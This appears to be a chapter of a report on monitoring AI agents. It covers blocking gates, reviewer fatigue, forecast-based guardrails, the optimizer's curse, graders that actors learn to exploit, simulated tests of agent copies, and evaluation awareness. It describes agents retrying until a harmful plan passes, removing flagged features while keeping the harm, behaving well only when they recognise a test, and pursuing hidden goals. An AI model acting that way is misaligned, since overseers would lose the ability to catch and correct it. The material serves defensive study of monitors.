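A monitor can instead block the action and ask for a revision. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around it. A false alarm then usually costs one retry instead of ending the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks a person. (Letting an agent revise a plan until it passes creates risks of its own.)

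Sending flags to a person makes sense when the monitor is good enough to narrow the search but not to make the decision. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested this on finished runs in which an agent might have claimed success without achieving it. A small classifier based on word frequencies flagged 10% of the runs for review. Half of the flags were wrong, but they included 72% of the false successes. The best language-model judge found 13% with the same number of flags. The classifier took about a millisecond per check, and the judge took about four seconds.

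People become poor reviewers when they see too many harmless requests. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands. One command in each session was clearly dangerous. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while the automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

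The company was testing its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects. They also saw routine requests rather than ones a monitor had already flagged. But a reviewer who finds that 200 of 209 flags are false alarms would probably develop the same habit. Asking people about whole plans may work better. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests to run a single action. Users will have rejected some of those plans because they preferred another approach, not because they saw a danger.

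Of these responses, only automatic blocking prevents harm without relying on the agent or a person. It is also the most disruptive when the monitor is wrong. It suits actions that are hard to undo and can be delayed with little damage, such as deleting the audit logs.

### A monitor that works alongside the agent

*Misalignment monitoring*, part of OpenAI's developer documentation, describes a monitor in commercial use. It reviews an agent's reasoning and actions in sensitive situations, such as when the agent transfers private data or makes destructive changes. The monitor can stop a conversation, but it runs asynchronously, so the agent does not wait for the result of the review. The agent may already have finished an action when the monitor detects a problem, and stopping the conversation does not undo that action.

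On the office server, the logs could be gone before the alert arrived. This monitor therefore can't be relied on to stop an action before it happens, and OpenAI advises developers to keep other safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions.

The effect of a flag also depends on how a developer has connected the agent. The monitor can automatically stop requests through the Responses API, one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, only if they preserve the conversation's context in certain ways. For other Responses API requests, it can only send an alert, and it does not cover the separate Chat Completions API. When the monitor stops a request, the developer's program has to recognise the error, stop sending further actions instead of retrying, and show the problem to someone.

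OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* describes a monitor for the company's Astra models. OpenAI treats a flag from the monitor as a reason for review, not as proof that the agent did anything wrong. When a chat is paused, the user can read the findings and, if the option is available, allow the agent to continue. A conversation that the monitor stops in the API cannot resume.

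The standard in this system is what the user asked for, so the monitor would have no reason to flag an agent that deleted the audit logs on a user's clear instructions.

### Agents that don't use the forecasts they are offered

Advice works only if the agent asks for it or pays attention to it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) offered a world model to nine models that work with images and text. Four tasks involved acting in an environment, such as crossing a frozen lake without falling through or moving objects with a robot arm. At each step, the agent could act immediately or simulate an action first. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so inaccurate forecasts could not explain a poor result.

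The agents' use of the simulator varied widely. GPT-5 ran at least one simulation in 21% of these tasks, and Llama 4 Maverick did in almost all of them. In another set of tests, the models answered questions about pictures and could ask a video generator to show what would happen. GPT-5 never used the generator, and GPT-4o used it for 0.2% of the questions.

Access to the simulator rarely helped the agents complete tasks that required them to act. Average success fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one and rose by one or two percentage points for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. Maverick's success rate fell from 35% to 27% even though it used the simulator almost every time, but GPT-5's success on the frozen lake rose from 77% to 89%. When Qian and colleagues required the agents to simulate before acting, average performance on every task was lower than without the simulator.

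The agents often used simulations badly. Some kept planning the same move without making progress. Agents that ran more simulations succeeded less often, though this may be partly because they simulated more when a task was hard. Many used the simulator to confirm a single guess instead of comparing several possibilities. The researchers recommend simulating several options and choosing among them, as the consequence engine in Winfield's robots did before every move.

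These experiments measured task success, not safety, but they reveal a weakness in letting the agent decide whether to simulate. The agent is most likely to skip the simulation when it is confident in a false belief. For example, an office agent that wrongly believes the archive folder is permanent has no reason to simulate what will happen to the files in it.

### Forecasts as advice and as a gate

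*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* compares three arrangements. In the first, the agent acts without a forecast. In the second, the agent can request a forecast of what a proposed action would lead to, but it is free to ignore it. In the third, a gate uses the forecast to check each proposed action and sends blocked actions back for revision. The agent and the world model that made the forecasts normally used the same language model.

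Four models acted as agents in two environments, HarnessAudit and IS-Bench. HarnessAudit has office tasks with limits on which tools, files and information the agent may use. Its safety score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the agent kept within those limits. IS-Bench has simulated household tasks, and its strictest measure is the share of runs in which the agent completed the task and was confirmed to have done so safely. Each table cell lists the results without a forecast, with advice and with a gate, in that order.

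| Agent's model | Office: safety | Office: task completion | Household: confirmed safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0% / 24.2% / 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4% / 20.0% / 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3% / 28.9% / 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5% / 22.0% / 26.0% |

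On the office tasks, advice lowered the safety score for Qwen and GLM, while the gate raised it for all four models. On the household tasks, however, the gate raised confirmed safe success only for Gemini. Gemini, GLM and Terra also completed fewer household tasks with the gate, counting both safe and unsafe completions.

Some of these differences are probably chance. Terra's rate of safe success in the household tasks was 5.5 points lower with advice available, but it never asked for a forecast, so the content of the forecasts can't have caused the drop. On the office tasks, Qwen's safety score varied between 76.8 and 78.8 across three runs without forecasts. GLM's and Gemini's scores changed by no more than that with advice.

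Advice does seem to lower Qwen's safety score. When the researchers repeated Qwen's office test with Gemini and then DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the world model, advice lowered the score by 5.9 and 4.8 points. The gate raised it by 2.7 and 3.7 points, less than the 8.3-point gain when Qwen was its own world model.

Qwen may have treated a favourable forecast as permission. In one record from the office tasks, an agent prepared a compliance report, asked for a forecast and received one of zero risk. It then filed the report as planned, and the benchmark recorded that it had broken an access rule. Agents on the office tasks changed their next action after a forecast in about 90% of recorded cases, but this rarely turned an unsafe action into a safe one.

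Both arrangements used more computing. On the office tasks, the agent used an average of about 135,000 tokens per task without forecasts, 288,000 with advice and 850,000 with the gate. The gate therefore multiplied token use by 6.3 on the office tasks, and it multiplied it by 3.2 on the household tasks. Every revision needs another forecast, so token use is especially high when the gate blocks an agent repeatedly.

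### Accuracy that hides missed risks

The researchers also tested the forecasts separately, by having seven models predict risks in recorded runs. At a horizon of one, the model judges whether the proposed action is risky. At a horizon of six, it judges whether the sixth action in the recording, counting the proposed one, is risky, so it has to anticipate both what the agent will do and whether that will be harmful. The longest horizon tested was six in the office and three in the household.

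Recall often fell beyond the first action while accuracy hardly changed. This can happen because most actions are harmless, so a model is usually right when it predicts no risk. For example, if 10 of 100 actions are risky, a model that catches 8 of them and raises 4 false alarms is right 94% of the time. If it catches only 3 at a longer horizon and raises 1 false alarm, it is still right 92% of the time, although its recall has fallen from 80% to 30%.

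The decline varied between models, and recall sometimes recovered at later horizons. Giving a model the task's rules could improve recall, even when it did not produce the highest accuracy. An operator therefore shouldn't choose a world model on accuracy alone, because a less accurate model may miss fewer harmful actions.

A predictive monitor is meant to catch delayed harm, so a fall in recall at longer horizons is a particular problem. A monitor that can reliably judge only the next action offers little more than a reactive monitor and costs more to run.

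### Scrambled forecasts

A gate can make an agent safer even if nobody understands its forecasts. The researchers altered the forecasts on the office tasks to test whether their content mattered. In four versions, they deleted the explanation, damaged its key words, or replaced it with unrelated or uninformative text, but the gate still used the original verdict on whether an action was risky. A fifth version reversed both the verdict and the explanation, so the gate blocked actions the world model considered safe and allowed those it considered risky.

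Qwen's safety score was 85.1 with the real explanation and 88.6 with one on an unrelated subject, but its task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9 with the unrelated one. A correct block can prevent harm even if its explanation is useless, but the agent then has to guess how to continue. The result does not show that Qwen would have been as safe with worthless forecasts, because the blocks were still based on the original verdicts.

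Instead of forecasting the outcome of each proposed action, the researchers also tried running the action in a separate copy of the environment and checking what happened. The table gives the safety score first and task completion second.

| Arrangement | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Gate with normal forecasts | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
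| Gate with reversed forecasts | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Gate with tested outcomes | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

With the reversed gate, which blocks actions that look safe, the agent got the highest safety scores but finished almost no work. Most proposed actions are harmless, so the gate blocked nearly everything, and an agent that does nothing breaks few rules. Ranking monitors by safety score alone would therefore put the worst one in the study first.

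*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* concludes that agents do not faithfully use the content of forecasts, which fits Qwen and GLM better than Gemini. Gemini evidently benefited from accurate information. Deleting the explanation, damaging it or replacing it with unrelated text lowered Gemini's scores for both safety and completed work. Giving it tested outcomes instead of normal forecasts raised its safety score by about 10 points and slightly increased the work it completed. For Qwen and GLM, testing each action made little difference to safety, and later violations still occurred because a correct verdict on one action doesn't make the next one safe.

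### What a test of a monitor should report

A test should report the false-alarm rate and the recall at every horizon the monitor is meant to cover. An operator can then calculate precision using the base rate of harmful plans in their own office. Accuracy can't replace these figures, and precision measured on a test where half the plans are harmful is of little use.

The test should also report how much work the agent completed. On the office server, a monitor that blocks every command would preserve the audit records until the disk fills up, and would get full marks on a test that checked only whether the records survived. The share of tasks completed safely is more informative than separate averages for safety and completion, because an agent can raise both averages by acting safely on some tasks and completing others.

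Finally, a test needs a control with scrambled forecasts. If the agent does as well with a scrambled forecast as with the real one, the forecast's content isn't helping. Most of the altered forecasts in the study kept the original verdict, so a second control should shuffle the verdicts among the actions. The gate would then block the same share of actions but choose them at random. If the agent is just as safe under that gate, the monitor's predictions aren't making it safer, and the operator could get the same safety by interrupting the agent at random.

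## Errors introduced by selection and by the simulation itself

A monitor can do well on a fixed set of test plans and worse in use, because an agent doesn't submit plans at random. It may consider many and submit the one with the highest score, which can be high because the plan is good or because the monitor overrated it. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this bias in *The Optimizer's Curse*, which is about analysts who rank investments and other options by estimated value. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that ranks plans by a monitor's score.

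### The best score out of a hundred

Suppose the office agent generates 100 plans for the full server, all with a true value of 0. The monitor scores each plan with an independent error drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score of a randomly picked plan is right on average, but the agent submits the plan with the highest score. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives 5.015 as the average gap between the highest and lowest of 100 such draws. Because the bell curve is symmetric, the highest draw is on average half that distance above 0, so the monitor overrates the submitted plan by about 2.5 on average.

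Each added plan increases the bias, but by less than the one before. The average overrating is 0.85 with three plans and 1.54 with ten, according to Smith and Winkler's figures, reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019).

These averages understate the effect on a gate with a fixed threshold. If a plan needs a score of 2 to pass, a single worthless plan has about a 2.3% chance of passing, while the chance that at least one of 100 worthless plans passes is about 90%.

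The bias doesn't depend on the bell curve. Ben-Haim gives a short proof that applies to any unbiased scores. Let V be a plan's score and μ its true worth, let c be the plan the agent chooses and b the plan that is really best. Then

V(c) − μ(c) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)

because c has the highest score, so V(c) is at least V(b), and b has the highest worth, so μ(c) is at most μ(b). The right-hand side is the error on one particular plan, which averages 0. The left-hand side is the error on the chosen plan, so it must average 0 or more.

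The bias is largest when the plans are equally good, and shrinks as the differences in their values grow. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three plans worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, with the same errors as before.

| Gap between plans, Δ | Average overrating of the chosen plan | Best plan chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
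| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Because of a mistake in the simulation, the original 2006 paper put the overrating at 0.22 for a gap of 1 and 0.05 for a gap of 2. The bias is more persistent than readers of that paper would have thought.

Errors that affect all the plans equally don't cause this problem. If the monitor overrates every plan that uses the archive folder by the same amount, it still ranks those plans correctly. But if the operator uses a threshold to decide which plans can proceed, the error may let all of them through when they should have been stopped.

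### Discounting a high score

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with a prior estimate, meaning what one would have expected the plan to be worth before scoring it. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, sets out the calculation for bell-curve errors:

corrected score = αV + (1 − α)m

α = 1 / (1 + (σ_error / σ_true)²)

Here m is the prior estimate, σ_error is the typical size of the monitor's errors, and σ_true is how widely the plans' true values vary. In the example with 100 equal plans, σ_true is 0, so α is 0 and every corrected score is correctly 0.

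The correction can also change which plan scores highest. Suppose plans for the server are worth 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The agent has a familiar archiving plan, which the monitor can score to within about 1, and a plan to restructure the whole storage system, which it can score only to within about 4.

| Plan | Score | σ_error | α | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive the logs | 8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4 |
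| Restructure the storage | 10 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.0 |

Without the correction the agent would restructure the storage, mostly because the monitor knows so little about that plan.

titotal simulated a similar choice among 30 charities. Their true effects came from the same distribution, but for half of them the errors were four times as large. Picking the highest estimate led to one of these uncertain charities in 93% of runs. When the choice was between the best-looking charity of each type, the uncorrected estimates pointed to the wrong one about 70% of the time, and the corrected ones to the right one about 75% of the time.

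If the monitor's scores are equally uncertain and the prior estimate is the same for every plan, the correction lowers the high scores without changing their order. The agent then submits the same plan as before, but the plan's score may no longer reach the threshold.

The numbers in the formula are hard to estimate. An operator sees scores, which mix true differences with errors, and rarely finds out what a rejected plan would have done. titotal adds that errors are often correlated, extreme errors may be more common than a bell curve predicts, and a badly estimated correction can make matters worse. A cruder discount may be more practical. GiveWell, an organisation that ranks charities, multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13 because the evidence that they raise income comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment. An operator could similarly discount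 the score of any kind of plan that the monitor has rarely observed being carried out.

Extra checking can also focus on the plans that look best, since that is where the bias is. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends putting the most effort into testing whether those options are as good as they seem, and penalising any remaining uncertainty. For the office agent, this would mean running the top few plans on a copy of the server before approving one.

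### Trying again after a refusal

Selection also happens one proposal at a time. SafePred and Claude Code's auto mode both send a blocked action back to the agent, which proposes something else. If the monitor misses 5% of harmful proposals and its errors are independent, the probability that at least one of ten harmful proposals passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

With three proposals it is about 14%, and with 20 about 64%.

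An agent that fixes the problem after the first refusal poses much less risk than one whose every revision is harmful. Let s be the share of its proposals that are safe and m the share of harmful ones that the monitor misses. If the monitor passes every safe proposal and the agent keeps going until something passes, the probability that the accepted plan is harmful is

(1 − s)m / (s + (1 − s)m)

With m at 5%, the chance that the proposal that finally passes is harmful is about 5% if half the proposals are safe and 31% if only a tenth are. If none are safe, any that passes is harmful. A monitor that is adequate for one agent can therefore be nearly useless for another that rarely proposes anything safe.

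In practice, a monitor's errors are not independent across attempts. A monitor that recognises a harmful deletion once will probably recognise it again in slightly different words, which lowers the risk. But if the monitor explains its objection, the agent may remove the objectionable feature and leave the harm. A monitor sometimes approves the same proposal on a later attempt, as the gate in the household test did when it let the agent pour water beside the live power strip.

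Capping the number of attempts, as auto mode does, limits the problem. The monitor should also take earlier refusals into account instead of evaluating each proposal separately, because a plan that scores just inside the threshold after nine blocked versions deserves more suspicion than the same plan on a first attempt.

### Turner's argument against aiming at the evaluation

In the cases so far, the agent has benefited from the monitor's errors by accident, but an agent whose goal is a high score would look for them. In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, Alex Turner (2022) criticises designs in which an "actor" proposes plans to a "grader" and is motivated only to find the plan with the highest grade.

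In one example, designers want an AI system to make diamonds, so they build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce. If the training works as intended, the actor, the part of the system that chooses plans, seeks plans with high estimates. A plan can get a high estimate by producing many diamonds or by misleading the grader, and the actor has no reason to prefer the first. Successful training therefore produces an actor that searches for the grader's mistakes, and the designers have to protect the grader from it.

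Turner illustrates the alternative with two imaginary children. One cares about doing things his mother would evaluate as working hard, and the other cares about working hard. The first gains by fooling his mother (or his own idea of her), but the second doesn't. When the second child notices that chatting with his friends about a video game will distract him in class, he walks away. He makes a plan and predicts its results, but he does so in order to work hard, not to get a high evaluation.

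He therefore objects to agents that want high evaluations for their own sake, not to every use of grading. Someone who thinks of a few plans and picks the one that feels best isn't trying to maximise the feeling, and rewarding an agent during training doesn't necessarily make it want rewards. In 2022 he was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an equally capable actor, and about 90% confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter. These estimates were his own judgement and didn't come from experiments.

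Checking an agent's plans need not create the motivation that Turner describes. If the office agent wants to free disk space and the monitor only checks its plan, the agent isn't pursuing the monitor's score. Letting the agent revise its plan gives it more reason to pursue that score, because passing the check becomes a step towards freeing the space. Training an agent on a monitor's verdicts strengthens this incentive further, and can remove the signs of misconduct while the misconduct continues.

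Turner prefers to make the agent care about the right thing directly, but developers may not know how to do that, or exactly what they want the agent to care about. They may still be able to recognise an unacceptable plan. Evaluators can also improve after each failure, and can object to suspicious features of a plan as well as to its predicted results. These are reasons to use evaluation, but they don't show that it could withstand an agent set on defeating it.

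### Narrower searches and separate evaluators

Turner recommends closing off large parts of the search instead of having an agent consider every possible plan. He expects little trouble from misleading inputs when an agent has only a few possible actions, but considerable trouble if an action can be as rich as three paragraphs of English. In the extreme case, the agent may choose only from plans that people have already approved, which leaves it nothing to exploit but also keeps it from coming up with anything those people hadn't thought of.

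Searching fewer plans tends to produce a worse choice, even in ordinary use. Suppose the plans' true values and the monitor's errors both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring plan out of 100 is then really about 1.8 better than average, and the monitor overrates it by another 1.8. With ten plans, both figures fall to about 1.1, so the score is more accurate but the plan is worse. If errors followed this pattern, it would be better to search widely and lower the winning score to correct for the overrating. The reason to search narrowly is that a capable agent might find rare plans that the monitor gets wildly wrong, and a bell curve doesn't account for errors of that kind.

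Adding evaluators helps less than one might expect if the agent selects plans by their combined score. With 100 equally good plans, averaging the scores of two independent evaluators reduces the overrating from 2.5 to about 1.8, and averaging four reduces it to about 1.25. Turner similarly rejects adding graders as a solution, because an actor that wants a high grade will search for plans that mislead the whole panel.

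An evaluator that takes no part in the selection is more useful. If the agent picks the winning plan using the first monitor's scores, a second monitor with independent errors will give that plan an average score of 0, which is its true worth. This works only while the agent doesn't receive the second monitor's scores. If each refusal goes back to the agent as guidance for another attempt, the agent soon selects on those scores too. An operator could avoid this by sending the second monitor's flags to a person and ending the task.

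### How planning finds the gaps in a world model

Selecting the plan with the highest predicted value makes gaps in a world model more dangerous. Suppose a world model predicts 95 of the office agent's 100 plans correctly, but for the other five it omits a harm, such as a scheduled job that will erase the archive, and so overrates each by 3 points. A plan chosen at random has a 5% chance of being one of these five. If the plans' true values vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the plan with the highest predicted value is one of the five about 98% of the time.

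An operator who tested the world model on randomly chosen plans would measure 95% accuracy and might be satisfied. The operator would find the gap in accuracy only by also testing the plans the agent prefers. Forecasts can also become less reliable further into the future, so a plan whose harm falls beyond the forecast horizon is more likely to pass the check than one that does equal harm immediately.

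People are among the easiest things to leave out of a simulation. A model of the server may represent every file and process but none of the forty people who use it. If the agent moves the logs to a shared folder, the model predicts that they will stay there, but a user who is short of space may delete the unfamiliar folder. People also adapt to the agent. Once the administrator stops reading its requests, any plan whose safety depends on his review becomes riskier, even though the server hasn't changed.

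### One model in two roles

Using the same language model as both the agent and the monitor's world model is convenient, but the two may then make the same mistakes. If the agent wrongly treats the archive folder as permanent, a monitor built on the same model may well do so too, and its forecast will support the plan.

In the bell-curve example, suppose the agent picks the best of 100 equally good plans by its own forecast, and the monitor then scores that plan. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the monitor overrates the plan by 2.5ρ standard deviations on average. With independent errors, the average overrating is 0, so the monitor provides a real check. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 1.25 standard deviations. If the errors are identical, the monitor overrates the plan as much as the agent did, and its score adds no information.

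An operator can estimate how often the monitor misses the agent's mistakes by taking past tasks where the agent's forecast was wrong and counting how often the monitor's was wrong too. Suppose the agent and the monitor are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 1% of cases. If both are wrong in 6%, the monitor misses 60% of the agent's mistakes, even though its overall accuracy is 90%.

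Switching to another model doesn't guarantee an improvement. In the office-task forecasting tests, the gate helped Qwen less when other models made the forecasts, though those models may have been worse at forecasting. Two models from different companies may also have learned the same error from similar training text. Checking the folder's settings directly doesn't depend on what either model learned.

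### Testing a copy of the agent

Forecasts of single plans can't show what an agent would do in a situation it hasn't met. In *The "big red button" is too late*, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) propose testing an agent's decisions in a simulated world while it keeps working in the real one. The "big red button" stands for proposals to let people interrupt an AI system without the system learning to resist. Arnold and Scheutz object that a button is useful only if people know when to press it, and by the time they know, the system may already have done harm.

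The "ethical core" treats the AI system as a black box. The system runs inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer that another program can pause and copy, and the core runs in a layer underneath. At irregular intervals, the core sets up a simulation that matches the system's current surroundings, saves a copy of the system, and starts the copy with its sensors and controls connected to the simulation.

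A scenario generator then presents the copy with a goal and an ethically charged situation for which the designers know an acceptable response. If the copy responds acceptably, the core discards it and the original continues. If the copy fails, the core stops both, but first a separate shutdown program brings the original into a safe state, since a robot that lost power might drop what it was carrying.

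When the test runs on a copy, the original can still react to real events, and nobody has to erase the test from its memory afterwards. In one of their examples, a rescue robot scores points for reporting the locations of wounded people and learns that it can score more by wounding healthy ones. A simulated encounter with a healthy person could expose this before the robot met a real one. For the office agent, the core could simulate a full server on which the agent has permission to delete the audit logs, which would test the preference that stays hidden while the real agent lacks that permission.

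Arnold and Scheutz say that passing simulated tests does not guarantee ethical behaviour. Even in a perfect simulation, an agent that would behave badly in 1% of scenarios has about a 37% chance of passing 100 tests in a row. A 95% chance of catching it would require 299 tests. The scenarios also have to resemble what the agent will face, and someone has to decide which outcomes count against the agent. The proposal doesn't yet distinguish between doing harm, helping another system do it and failing to prevent it. It also can't assess effects that take a long time to appear, such as a way of sharing out resources that looks fair on a small scale but eventually causes shortages.

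They would prefer to verify an agent whose ethical principles are explicit in its design, as Dennis and colleagues did with their robot. The ethical core is for agents that nobody can inspect well enough to verify.

### When the agent can tell that it is a test

A test measures an agent's ordinary behaviour only if the agent doesn't treat the test as a special case. Arnold and Scheutz compare the problem to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which reduced their emissions during official tests. Evaluation awareness is an AI system's corresponding ability to recognise that it is being tested.

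Suppose an agent would delete protected records in 10% of real situations. It recognises 80% of the tests and behaves well in all of those. The measured rate is then

0.10 × (1 − 0.80) = 2%

and more tests of the same kind will only make the operator more confident in the wrong number.

Arnold and Scheutz put the core outside the virtual machine so that the agent can't inspect it, and call for enough different scenarios to avoid repetition. They also argue that a program can easily generate a dilemma together with its solution, while the agent has the much harder task of working out the solution from what it perceives. But an agent may recognise a dilemma as artificial without solving it. Ethically charged situations are rare in office work, so a server that suddenly offers permission to destroy evidence could look like a test however well engineers have copied the files.

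Researchers can test an agent's awareness of being tested by mixing records of tests with records of real work and measuring how well the agent separates them, using the same AUROC measure as for a probe. Just asking the agent whether it is in a test is not enough. An agent may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so if its reasoning rarely mentions being tested, that is only weak evidence that it is unaware. A probe for awareness could respond to the scene instead, as other probes have. An agent that recognises a test might behave no differently, so researchers also need to compare its behaviour in matched situations that do and don't look like tests.

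Some results already covered are consistent with this concern but don't prove it. Tests in more realistic environments have found higher rates of unsafe behaviour, which could mean that agents behave better when a test looks artificial, or that realistic environments offer more ways to go wrong. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal only with business customers. This shows that a model can keep two patterns of behaviour separate, but not how often models learn to do so on their own.

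### When the simulation isn't sealed

The opposite mistake is to treat real actions as simulated ones. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A misconfigured evaluation can cause harm even if the people running it believe it can't.

Arnold and Scheutz's design relies on the same belief. They see no danger in shutting down the copy at any moment, because it runs entirely in the simulation. If an engineer leaves one of the copy's connections attached to the real world, the copy can do real damage while facing a situation the core designed to tempt it. The original may meanwhile be working normally, so a monitor that watches only the original would miss the damage.

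A copy of the office server needs the same care. If it still holds the real password for the company's mail system, an agent being tested on whether it would send the logs to a stranger could actually send them. Engineers can use dummy logs to limit what a mistake would reveal, and can remove real passwords and block outside connections before the agent starts. They can also keep the gate switched on for any action that would reach outside the copy, and have someone other than the test's author check the connections.
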